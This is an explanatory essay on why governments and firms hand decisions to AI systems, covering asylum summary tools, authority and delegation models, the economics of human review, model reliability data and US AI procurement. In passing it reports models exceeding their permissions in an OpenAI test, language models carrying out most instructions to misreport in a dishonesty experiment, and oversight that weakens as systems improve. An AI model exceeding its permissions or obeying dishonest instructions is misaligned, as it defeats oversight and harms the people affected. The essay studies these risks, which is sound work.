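# Why organisations and governments hand decisions to AI systems, with early examples from healthcare and government

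## What it means to hand a decision to an AI system

Delegating a decision to AI means letting an AI system do the reasoning that determines the outcome, whether or not a person still signs it off. Doctors, consultancies and government departments already delegate some decisions, mostly to language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, summarise and draft in ordinary language. They do it to save time and money, and sometimes because the system is more accurate than the staff. An organisation that delegates because a system is reliable should stop if the system proves unreliable, but one that delegates because it is short of staff may carry on anyway.

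An official at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, might decide an asylum claim with the help of a tool that summarises the interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. Suppose the official, on a busy afternoon, reads only the summary, finds the claimant's story inconsistent and refuses the claim. The refusal goes out in the official's name, but it is unclear whether the official or the tool made the decision.

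The case is hypothetical and would break the rules. The Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026), in the written answer *Asylum*, told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence and cannot use the tool to decide a claim. The pilot figures also suggest that officials were still reading. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that officials with summaries got through transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32 per cent, which leaves about 49 minutes per case.

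If the official does skip the transcript, the minister's statement is still true in one sense, since the tool issues no decisions. But the official has judged the claimant's credibility on evidence the tool selected. If the claimant explained the gap in the dates on page 31 of the transcript and the summary omits it, the explanation played no part in the refusal. The official did some reasoning about the remaining evidence, but the software's selection may well have already settled the claim.

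### What a language model does to a file

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text and adding it. Its summary of a document is therefore new writing, not a set of extracts. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, points out that because the Home Office tools generate text, they can reframe or omit facts that bear on the decision.

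Hallucination is false content that a language model presents as fact, such as a source that does not exist. It is a real problem and gets most of the attention, but omissions from a summary are harder to detect. A reader who knows the subject may notice a strange claim, but can find an omission only by reading the original, which the summary was meant to spare them. Even spot checks were slow in the pilot version of the asylum summary tool, because its summaries gave no references to the transcript. The designers had left out the references to keep the pilot technically simple, and some users told the Home Office that they saved little time as a result.

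Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, contrast older rule-based systems, which follow predefined rules and scripts, with language models, which can respond to text that nobody anticipated. A rule-based benefits calculator can apply an income threshold ten thousand times without error, and an auditor can find the line of code that applied it, but the calculator cannot use a handwritten letter explaining why the claimant missed an appointment. A language model can read a scan of the letter, weigh the excuse and draft the reply.

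The benefits calculator needs a specification, a budget and usually a contract, so somebody senior has to agree to it. But an official can open a chatbot in a browser and paste the letter in without any procurement decision, and the department may have no record of the delegation.

### A ladder of five steps

Engineers have long ranked automation by how much the machine does. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The levels of driving automation are a later, related scale. Five levels are enough for decisions in hospitals and government offices.

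1. The system finds information. A caseworker types a question about a country and gets back the relevant policy notes. (The Home Office's policy search tool does this, though it also summarises what it finds.)
2. The system summarises. A caseworker gets a short account of a long interview.
3. The system recommends. Hospital prescribing software proposes a dose for a patient with weak kidneys, and the doctor accepts it or types in another.
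4. The system decides unless a person objects. Software sorts a hospital's referral letters, and each patient joins the queue it picks unless a nurse moves the letter by the end of the day.
5. The system decides alone. An automated insulin pump reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the background dose every few minutes, with nobody approving each change.

The insulin pump uses no language model and does one narrow job, and many patients are better off with it. So a high step need not be reckless. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) explain why in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which sorts AI agents (systems that take actions as well as produce text) by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let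 a weaker one run unattended on a simple, well-defined task.

A system's autonomy does not have to match its capability, so some systems may be given more autonomy than their capability justifies. An office with a backlog can change a setting so that a mediocre system that used to recommend decisions now makes them unless someone objects.

The ladder also describes arrangements as they were designed, which may differ from how they are used. The asylum tool is designed only to summarise, but when an official reads nothing else, it also determines which details of the case the official sees.

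### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over the outcome. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals.

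Their model has a boss and a subordinate. The subordinate investigates a set of possible projects and proposes one. The boss can investigate too, at some cost in time. If she succeeds, she picks the project she likes best and the proposal makes no difference. If she learns nothing, she approves the proposal, because any other choice would be a guess and probably a worse one. She isn't being lazy; given what she knows, approving is her best move. Her expected payoff is

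$$u_P = E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

Here $E$ is the probability that the boss informs herself and $e$ the probability that the subordinate does. $B$ is the value to her of her own best choice, $\alpha$ is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's preferred choice, and $g_P(E)$ is the value she loses to the effort of informing herself. The subordinate has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability $(1-E)e$.

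Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI system takes the subordinate's place. The official has time to master three files in ten and the system always has a proposal, so $E = 0.3$ and $e = 1$. The system's proposals are worth 95 per cent of what the official would achieve with full knowledge. The system then settles 70 per cent of the cases, and the loss in value is 3.5 per cent ($0.7 \times 0.05$). Someone looking only at results would hardly notice that control had moved, and the signatures would not reveal it at all.

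Overload lowers $E$. In the model, paying attention to any one subordinate gets harder as the boss has more to watch, so each extra subordinate (or file) leaves her knowing less about the others. Urgency also lowers $E$, because the sooner a decision loses its value, the less thoroughly she checks it. A caseworker with a queue and a deadline faces both overload and urgency.

Aghion and Tirole's theory only partly fits AI. In their model, a subordinate has his own interests and works harder when he expects the boss not to overrule him, which is one of their main reasons for giving a subordinate the formal right to decide. This reason mostly doesn't apply to a language model, which does not search a file more thoroughly because someone has promised to accept its answer. Their argument about real authority still applies, because it requires only a person who doesn't know the file and a proposal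 from a system that has processed it.

*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction to commercial AI systems. A system that supplies the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers still sign off, which Park calls "delegated judgement". Park adds that the vendor's training of the model limits the recommendations a customer can get from it. In Park's experiments with business dilemmas, Meta's Llama model was much less able after this training to change its recommendation when the context changed. Customers can rewrite their prompts but cannot redo the training, so some of the control an official gives up may pass to a vendor that has never seen the case.

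### What a human in the loop can change

The usual safeguard is a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. The Home Office cites this principle for both of its asylum tools. If the system's decision takes effect unless a person objects, that person is only supervising, and specialists tend to call this "human on the loop".

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, show that the phrase "human in the loop" can accurately describe systems that give the person very different degrees of influence. They treat the person as a source that the program queries partway through a computation, and ask whether the person's reply can alter the result. In their example, a route planner that offers one route to accept or reject allows only "trivial monitoring", because the driver can stop the process but cannot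 change the route. A planner that lets the driver choose among several routes allows an "endpoint action". In an "involved interaction", the driver and the planner go back and forth over when to leave, how many stops to make and what kind of road to prefer.

A reviewer who can only approve or reject a finished decision letter is doing trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues accept that this can still be a crucial safeguard, because some outputs need to be stopped, but they think it is fragile. A person in such a passive role is prone to fatigue, automation bias (accepting an automated recommendation despite evidence against it) and lack of nerve. The reviewer's name is still on the letter, and Chiodo and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who takes the blame for a faulty machine and so helps to keep it in use.

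### Three hard cases

Observers often cannot tell whether someone has delegated a decision to an AI system. One test is to imagine that the system had given a plausible but wrong output. If the person would have followed it just as readily, the system's reasoning determined the decision.

Two reviewers who approve every output have identical approval records, even if only one of them has delegated the decision to the system. One may read each file, reach her own view and find that the output matches it every time. She would reject a wrong output, so she has delegated nothing. The other approves every output without opening the files. He would approve a wrong one too, so he has delegated the whole decision.

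A minister who asks a chatbot for a second opinion is harder to classify. If she has read the papers, and the chatbot raises an objection that she then works through with her officials, she has taken advice. If the chatbot agrees with her and she stops reading, she still chooses the policy, but the chatbot has reduced how much she knows when she does, which lowers $E$ in Aghion and Tirole's terms. If she asks before reading anything and then looks through the briefing for support, the chatbot's opinion is the first she gets, and quite possibly the only one.

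A doctor who has chosen a drug may use software to check the dose. She will probably notice if it shows ten times the normal dose, but she may well prescribe a dose that is a fifth too high for the patient's age and kidneys. She has kept the choice of drug and the outer limits of the dose, and delegated the fine adjustment. Doctors did much the same with printed dosing tables long before AI, and the practice is sensible. But unlike a printed table, which gives every reader the same figure and has an editor answerable for it, a language model can give different figures for the same question on different days, and can make one up.

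Delegation comes in degrees, and a person can delegate one part of a decision while keeping the rest. Describing a decision as delegated is not in itself a criticism.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Swapping in wrong outputs takes some effort, but an organisation can read the override rate, the share of outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, straight from its logs. A low rate does not prove that the system works.

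Imagine two offices that each process 1,000 outputs and override 10. In one, the system made 10 errors and the reviewer caught them all. In the other, the system made 100 errors, the reviewer caught 10, and 90 wrong decisions went out. Both offices report an override rate of 1 per cent. The rate depends on how often the system errs and on how often the reviewer notices, and a single number cannot separate the two. (It also includes the times when the reviewer overrules a correct output, which muddies things further.)

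High dismissal rates are also hard to interpret. Doctors dismiss most warnings from hospital prescribing software. Most of these dismissals are justified because the software warns too readily, but some of the dismissed warnings are correct and important.

Telling the offices apart requires information from outside the log. A second official could decide a random sample of cases from the full files, without seeing the system's output, and compare the results. A manager could plant known errors and count how many the officials report. Timing also helps a little, since an official who approves a case in two minutes can't have read a 50-page transcript. According to University of York guidance on human control, people can override a system only where they have the time, knowledge and skills to do so, and an organisation can check for those before it looks at override rates. All of these checks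 take staff time, which the system was supposed to save.

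## Why a more reliable system makes human review look wasteful

Reviewing an AI output takes staff time on every case, but it helps only when the output is wrong and the reviewer notices. If the system improves, reviews take as long as before but prevent fewer errors. An organisation that weighs the time spent against the errors prevented will at some point stop reviewing, even if nobody has become careless.

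### When a review pays for itself

Let $a$ be the system's error rate and $d$ the share of its errors that a reviewer catches and corrects. Reviewers make mistakes too, so let $f$ be the share of correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly overturns. A wrong decision costs $L$, whether the system or the reviewer caused it, and a review costs $c$. Reviewing every case pays when

$$L\,[a d-(1-a)f]>c$$

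The term $ad$ is the chance that a review repairs an error, and $(1-a)f$ is the chance that it introduces one.

In an invented example, a wrong decision costs £1,000 and a review costs £20. The reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors and wrongly overturns 1 per cent of correct outputs. A system with an error rate of 10 per cent makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. The reviewer corrects 60 of them but wrongly overturns 9 of the 900 correct outputs, a net reduction of 51 errors. Review therefore saves an average of £51 a case and costs £20, so the organisation keeps it.

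Now the vendor releases a better model, with an error rate of 2 per cent. It makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, of which the same reviewer corrects 12, while spoiling about 10 of the 980 correct outputs. Review is now worth £2.20 a case and still costs £20. Preventing one wrong decision used to take about £390 of staff time and now takes about £9,100. The error rate at which review only just pays is

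$$a^*=\frac{c/L+f}{d+f}=\frac{0.02+0.01}{0.6+0.01}\approx 4.9\%$$

Even if review were free ($c=0$), the break-even error rate would be about 1.6 per cent, and below that this reviewer introduces more errors than she removes. The calculation may also overstate the value of review by holding $d$ at 60 per cent, because people who rarely see an error may look less hard. If $d$ fell to 40 per cent while the error rate was 2 per cent, review would increase the cost of errors by £1.80 a case, on top of its own £20 cost.

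An organisation can review some cases and not others. Suppose the 2 per cent average combines a difficult tenth of cases, perhaps those with missing documents, where the system errs 11 per cent of the time, and an easy remainder where it errs 1 per cent of the time. Reviewing a difficult case is then worth £57, and reviewing an easy one does slight harm. So the organisation should keep its reviewers and assign them to the difficult tenth. This works only if staff can recognise the difficult cases without first reviewing them, and a manager who looks only at the 2 per cent average won't see a reason to look for them.

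### Errors that other people pay for

So far $L$ has been a single number, but the organisation that makes a decision rarely bears the whole loss when the decision is wrong. The private loss is the part that falls on the organisation, and the social loss is the total, including what falls on everyone else. If a benefits agency wrongly stops a payment, it may have to handle a complaint and pay the arrears. The claimant may miss the rent and lose the flat, and the local council may have to rehouse the family. Many claimants never complain, and then the agency pays nothing.

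Suppose each error costs the agency £100 on average and society as a whole £5,000. With the same reviewer and an error rate of 10 per cent, review is worth £5.10 a case to the agency, so the agency drops it, even though it is worth £255 a case to society.

| Error rate | Worth of a review at a loss of £100 | At £1,000 | At £5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £5.10 | £51.00 | £255.00 |
| 5% | £2.05 | £20.50 | £102.50 |
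| 2% | £0.22 | £2.20 | £11.00 |
| 1% | −£0.39 | −£3.90 | −£19.50 |

If each review costs £20, the agency keeps reviews only when the system errs in more than about 34 per cent of cases. The public would want them kept at any error rate above about 2.3 per cent. Between those two rates, the agency saves money by dropping reviews that are worth more than they cost. The bottom two rows show that at a 2 per cent error rate, reviewing every case costs more than it saves, even when the full social loss is counted, so dropping blanket review doesn't always mean that someone has shifted costs onto the public.

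Anything that raises the private loss narrows the gap. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the agency would keep its reviewers if each error cost it at least £392 in compensation, fines or embarrassment. Fear of embarrassment can also lead to too much review, because a department that expects a newspaper scandal over any AI mistake, however trivial, may pay for reviews that prevent very little harm.

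### Savings can outweigh poor accuracy

The same arithmetic applies to the earlier decision to replace staff with a system. If the system saves £40 a case and each error costs the agency £100, the agency saves money as long as the system's error rate is less than 40 percentage points above its staff's. If the calculation instead uses the £5,000 that each error costs society, the £40 saving justifies an increase of only 0.8 percentage points.

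Suppose staff err in 5 per cent of cases and the system errs in 30 per cent. The extra errors cost the agency £25 a case, but it is still £15 a case better off using the system. It also has no financial reason to review the outputs, because 30 per cent is below its 34 per cent threshold for review. The total cost of the extra errors to everyone is £1,250 a case. An agency could therefore use a bad system without reviewing its outputs, even if it knew how bad the system was.

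So pressure to delegate does not depend on reliability. Park argues that organisations also adopt imperfectly accurate AI because it relieves shortages of attention and expertise. A manager who could never read every incoming case can have AI sort them all, and without the AI's mediocre summaries, the manager might have no summaries at all.

Only organisations that bear little of the loss from errors have an incentive to stop reviewing a poor system's decisions, but when a system is very reliable, even those that bear all of the loss have that incentive. The two kinds of organisation would also react differently if an audit found that the true error rate was 10 per cent rather than 2. One that bears £1,000 per error would bring its reviewers back, but one that bears £100 would not.

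### Delegating to someone who knows more

The review formula accounts for mistakes but not motives. Economists who study delegation usually worry that the better-informed party wants a different outcome. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, considers a principal, who has the right to decide, and a better-informed agent. The principal can delegate the decision, or keep it and ask the agent for advice. Dessein shows that the principal does better by delegating as long as their aims do not differ too much relative to the principal's uncertainty.

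A principal who only asks for advice keeps the decision, but an agent who wants more spending has a reason to exaggerate. The principal knows this and discounts what he tells her, so she decides without some of what he knows. If she delegates, she accepts his bias, but the decision uses everything he knows.

Suppose a grants officer knows only that the right award is somewhere between £0 and £1,000. If she always awards £500, her typical error is about £289 (the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight). An adviser who knows the right amount but always awards £100 too much has an error of £100, so she should let him decide. The same is true for any bias below £289. The general condition is $b^2<\sigma^2$, where $b$ is the adviser's bias and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the right amount given what she knows. In this example, the threshold stays the same if she can also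 ask for his advice and decide herself, because he would slant the advice, and relying on what she could infer from it would give her a larger typical error than accepting his bias.

An overworked official has a large $\sigma$, so overload pushes her towards delegating even when she somewhat distrusts the system. A more capable system does not change her $\sigma$, but it is closer to the adviser in the example, who knows the right answer and errs only through bias.

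Dessein also finds that keeping a right of veto typically leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict of aims is extreme. The likely reason is that an agent who expects a veto trims his proposals to what the principal will accept, so they reveal less of what he knows. People who review AI outputs often have little power beyond a veto. A language model drafting a decision letter does not ordinarily anticipate that veto, although a vendor that trained a model on users' approval might get drafts with a similar slant. Dessein's result is therefore a weak argument against letting people veto AI outputs, and the cost of the reviewer's time is a stronger one.

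Withholding the formal decision from an AI system may change less than it appears to. In a model by the economists Deimen and Szalay, one division of a firm gathers information and honestly reports its conclusions, but not the observations behind them, and the other division accepts the report. The informed division gets its way whichever of them has formal authority. An official who reads a summary instead of a transcript is in much the same position as the second division.

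### What "aims" means for an AI system

A language model has no salary or career to protect, so "aims" in Dessein's condition needs a different reading. One workable reading is that a system's aims diverge from the organisation's to the extent that its outputs lean in a direction the organisation would not choose with the same information. A system that errs in 4 per cent of asylum claims, half of them wrongly granted and half wrongly refused, is imprecise. A system with the same error rate whose errors are all refusals resembles an adviser who prefers to refuse, even if the lean is an accident of the training data.

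Vendors also deliberately train some leanings into their models, and customers cannot redo that training. In one of Park's experiments, models ranked the interests of different stakeholders in a business decision. Alignment training, which vendors use to steer a model towards values such as safety and honesty, moved the rankings in particular directions rather than making them neutral, and could reverse the order the model gave without it.

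Park also calculates how large a shift is needed to reverse a recommendation. If a model favours an option 90 per cent of the time under neutral wording, bringing it to an even split requires a shift of 0.51 nats, a unit of distance between probability distributions. The required shift rises to 1.61 nats at 99 per cent and 2.76 at 99.9 per cent. Systems seem reliable largely because they are consistent, but a very consistent system may be the hardest to move when a case calls for an exception.

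A system can reach a right answer while breaking its instructions, for example by searching records it had no permission to open. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but on a single test that OpenAI designed itself. A reviewer who sees only the finished answer would not notice that a system had exceeded its permissions.

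### How reliable models are in 2026

With £1,000 at stake and the reviewer described above, review costs more than it saves once a system is right in about 95 cases out of 100. The best-known measure of AI progress, the 50 per cent time horizon, uses a much lower success rate. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, gives skilled people and AI agents the same tasks and times the people. It then fits a curve that predicts how often an agent succeeds on tasks that take people a given amount of time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

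Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. But a model with a long horizon can still be unreliable, because it fails about half the time on tasks as long as its 50 per cent horizon. At a 50 per cent error rate, review is worth £295 a case.

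Models do better on tasks shorter than their horizon, but it is hard to tell how much better. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives horizons at 80 per cent success but none at 99 per cent, because measuring those would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to look similar. But results on long tasks are not enough to establish that a model is nearly perfect on short ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly changes between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30.

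The horizons are also rough estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that they could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while their doubling time changes by less than 10 per cent under different assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time may matter most for forecasting AI progress, but a hospital deciding whether to keep its reviewers this year needs to know how long the horizons are now.

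METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can mark. Tasks that need judgement are harder for the models and harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations they scored to be useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below" a year earlier.

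AI systems also fall short in ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models actual work tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Success also varies widely by task, according to internal figures that OpenAI published in *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports from these figures that agents completed without human help 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in the software that runs trained models. Even the 79 per cent rate is well short of break-even, and a firm that dropped review everywhere because of it would be making an expensive mistake.

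*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's benchmark. Naam calculates that, at 80 per cent success, the benchmark-based estimates of task length are 33 times the length of the tasks that agents manage at OpenAI, and 41 times the length of those at Google. These multiples are uncertain because the comparison relies on a conversion from a general capability index to METR's scale, and because some of the tasks that staff hand to agents may be impossible for anyone. The direction of the gap agrees with Hong's results and with METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

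Forecasting is the best evidence on the other side, since it requires judgement and forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce ($p = 0.935$). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute judged in July that AI agents had probably caught up with skilled forecasters on a second benchmark, ForecastBench. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that the best models could not compete.

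The best bots are not typical, however. A team of all 274 bots on Metaculus trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. An organisation that buys an ordinary product should not expect it to be as accurate as the ten best bots.

Review also becomes less useful when a system matches the experts, even if its error rate is still high. Good forecasters are often wrong, because the future is uncertain. Suppose a system is wrong on a quarter of its questions, and a reviewer with no better information catches 10 per cent of the errors and overturns 5 per cent of the correct answers. Her review makes things worse by £12.50 a case. It is pointless because $d$ is low, and $d$ falls whenever a system catches up with the people who check it, even if the task remains hard for both.

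### What an average error rate leaves out

Two systems that both err in 2 per cent of cases can pose very different risks. In the example, each error cost £1,000. Suppose instead that one error in a hundred costs £500,000, for example because the system missed a cancer. The average loss per error rises to about £6,000, and if the reviewer catches severe errors as often as the rest, review is worth £62 a case and should stay. But a severe error occurs only once in 5,000 cases on average. An organisation that judges the system on its first 2,000 cases has about a two-in-three chance of seeing none, and may drop review as a result.

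A single error can also affect many cases at once. If a system errs independently in 2 per cent of 10,000 cases, it will almost certainly make between 150 and 250 wrong decisions. If it instead has a 2 per cent chance of misapplying a rule that governs all 10,000, the expected number is still 200, but it will get either none or all of them wrong. Human officials make shared mistakes too, for instance when they all follow the same faulty guidance, but they also disagree, so a second official may give an applicant a different answer.

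METR's repeated runs suggest that model errors cluster on particular tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would not help with the tasks it always fails. One advantage of clustering is that shared errors form a pattern. Once someone finds it, a single correction can fix thousands of cases, which is rarely possible with scattered human slips.

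Someone has to review a system's decisions to find a pattern in its errors, and review is often how an organisation learns the error rate. If the organisation stops reviewing when the rate is 2 per cent and a model update then raises it to 8 per cent, its logs will look the same as before.

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes treating the system's authority as a dial that an organisation keeps adjusting. The final decision is a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from an independently validated method:

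$$u^{\text{Exec}}=\alpha\,u^{\text{AI}}+(1-\alpha)\,u^{\text{Ref}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0 (ignore the AI) to 1 (full delegation), and rises or falls with evidence of the system's past performance. Dixon keeps the system's self-reported confidence separate from that evidence, so high reported confidence cannot raise the weight. In simulations, the adjustable policy did best when AI quality was fragile, improving or high. When quality was persistently poor, a simpler rule that pulled decisions back towards the validated method did better.

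Averaging suits an investment portfolio, but an asylum claim has to be granted or refused, so the dial would have to control something else, such as the share of cases that people decide from the full file. Checking a random 5 per cent of 10,000 cases at £20 each would cost £10,000, against £200,000 for checking them all. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors would find about 6 in the sample if the error rate were 2 per cent and about 24 if it had risen to 8 per cent, which is enough to reveal the increase. The sample would probably miss a type of error that occurs once in 5,000 cases. The agency that bears £100 per error also has little reason to pay even for the sample, because it would not bring back full review until the error rate passed 34 per cent.

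## Other reasons to delegate, and what holds organisations back

The review formula treats an organisation as one decision-maker that weighs staff time against the cost of errors. In practice a caseworker uses the system, a director pays for it, and a minister may want the country to lead in AI. Each can have reasons to delegate that would still hold if the system turned out to be mediocre.

### Time and cover for the individual

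Gray Barrett, an official who helps US State Department staff adopt AI, estimates that the department's chatbot, StateChat, saves people about two hours a week on average, or 5 per cent of a 40-hour week (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Barrett is assessing his own department's tool, and his estimate covers time saved, not the quality of the work. Users save time immediately, but a mistake in a briefing may be discovered months later by someone else, or never.

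Staff also look for these savings without being asked. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27 per cent of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved. Staff may therefore delegate to AI even if their organisation refuses to buy a chatbot.

A system can also give its user cover, because someone who hands over a task can leave the unpleasant part unspoken. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, measured how far people take advantage of this. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one US cent per spot reported, so lying paid. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported its own rolls. The others had a machine report for them, and differed in how they instructed it:

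| How participants gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| No machine: they reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each of the six numbers | about 75% |
| They chose a set of example reports to train the machine | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People who turn a dial towards profit can cheat without mentioning lying, while those who write a rule such as "if the roll is 1, report 6" have to state the lie explicitly. A quarter of the rule-writers still cheated, which the researchers had not expected, so handing over the task seems to make people less honest even when they have to give explicit instructions.

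The experiment gives stronger support to the idea that delegation makes misconduct easier than to the idea that people delegate for cover. In a second study of 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. Köbis and colleagues predicted that more people would delegate when the interface was vaguer, but about half delegated whichever interface they were offered. Those who delegated cheated at much the same rates as in the first study.

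Most office workers instruct AI in ordinary language, and the results for written instructions were less dramatic. About a quarter of participants who wrote instructions asked for some cheating, and in the die game they requested no more cheating from machines than from human agents. Humans and machines differed more in how often they complied. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 95 per cent of such instructions in the die game and about 60 per cent in a second game, in which participants declared earnings for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross.

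Newer models have replaced the four that Köbis and colleagues tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of each user's instructions, but someone has to write such a ban for every task. The stakes in the study were also only a few cents. Still, an employee who balks at an improper instruction is a check on the manager who gave it, and a manager who replaces staff with software may lose that check without noticing. If a benefits manager tells a system to cut the backlog by a third, it may well reject incomplete claims, even though the manager never told it to.

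### Staff cuts and the loop

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington in October 2026 that always keeping a human in the loop is "untenable". He said cutbacks had left the department without the staff and contract support to do it. The tools would have to do the work, he said, "and then report back to us".

Rojas attached conditions, which Will sets out. AI agents should have "minimal privileges, minimal role". They should run without a person only where the agency has a very good risk management framework, has analysed its networks and has a strong "demilitarized zone", a buffer network between its internal systems and the internet. The agency would also monitor its networks and tools continuously on zero-trust principles, under which already being inside the network is not enough to give a user or program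 access. Rojas also wanted vendors to improve the AI in their products, and he wanted regulation.

Rojas argued that the department lacks the resources for review ($c$ in the review formula), not that agents make too few errors to justify it. His conditions mostly limit $L$, the damage that an error can do. This policy makes sense for agents that watch network traffic or patch software, which seems to be the kind of work he had in mind. It works badly for decisions about people, because a buffer network does not help a farmer whose grant application an agent has wrongly refused.

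Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, spoke at the same event and favoured keeping humans in the loop. He said that AI poses a real threat to security, and that someone who gives a gun to a child is still responsible for the consequences. Phogat's point about responsibility is hard to dispute, but Rojas still lacks reviewers. Their disagreement suggests that US agencies don't agree on what to do when they can't afford a safeguard.

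### AI for a dollar

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, has made AI almost free for federal agencies to try. Under its OneGov purchasing programme, an agency could get OpenAI's or Anthropic's tools for $1 and Google's for 47 cents, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform*. In September 2025 xAI offered its Grok models for 42 cents, which GSA (2025) described as the lowest price and longest duration to date. Each price covered a whole agency. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, making AI available to about 3.4 million people across government.

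When a tool costs a dollar, nobody has to show that it is accurate enough to justify its price, and a willing manager can start a trial that would once have needed a business case. This is a large part of the attraction for agencies. GSA says it wanted them to be able to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase.

The OpenAI, Google and Anthropic deals were due to end on 30 September 2026. Google's terms required customers to renew at a price per user, while OpenAI's subscriptions did not renew automatically and were priced in tiers by number of users. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, argues that agencies face the true costs of such deals when the deals end. The tools may not technically tie an agency to one product, but by then staff have built their routines and stored projects around them, so the agency cannot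 easily leave and has little bargaining power. FedScoop reports that she also pointed to a warning in federal purchasing rules about below-cost introductory prices.

*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares the AI deals with Microsoft's response to a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services and offered government customers a "free" security upgrade. Dudley concludes from that episode that offers presented as free still come with costs.

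So far the renewal terms are milder than Tillipman's warning might suggest. A GSA official said in August that some vendors had agreed to extend their offers and others were preparing new ones, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026). GSA (2026) then announced a successor agreement with OpenAI, due to run for 27 months from 1 October 2026. It gives agencies 50 per cent off usage, with no access fee, minimum order or commitment to spend, so agencies that use less pay less. It is also open to state, local and tribal governments.

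But the new agreement also charges agencies for each extra summary, which cost them nothing under the $1 deals. GSA warns buyers that usage costs can grow quickly without controls. Tillipman is probably right about agencies' dependence if they carry on as before and ask for bigger budgets, but she has probably overstated it if they cut back once they pay by use.

The original discount gives a rough idea of how much money is at stake. GSA says its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion and expanded access for roughly 3.5 million employees, a saving of about $400 each. These figures overstate the savings if some agencies would never have paid full price.

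### Rivals that have automated

Private firms also face pressure from competitors. If an insurer saves £40 a claim by letting software settle it, the insurer can cut its premiums, and customers will see the lower price long before they learn how it handles claims. Other insurers then face much the same pressure to do likewise, whether the software is good or bad.

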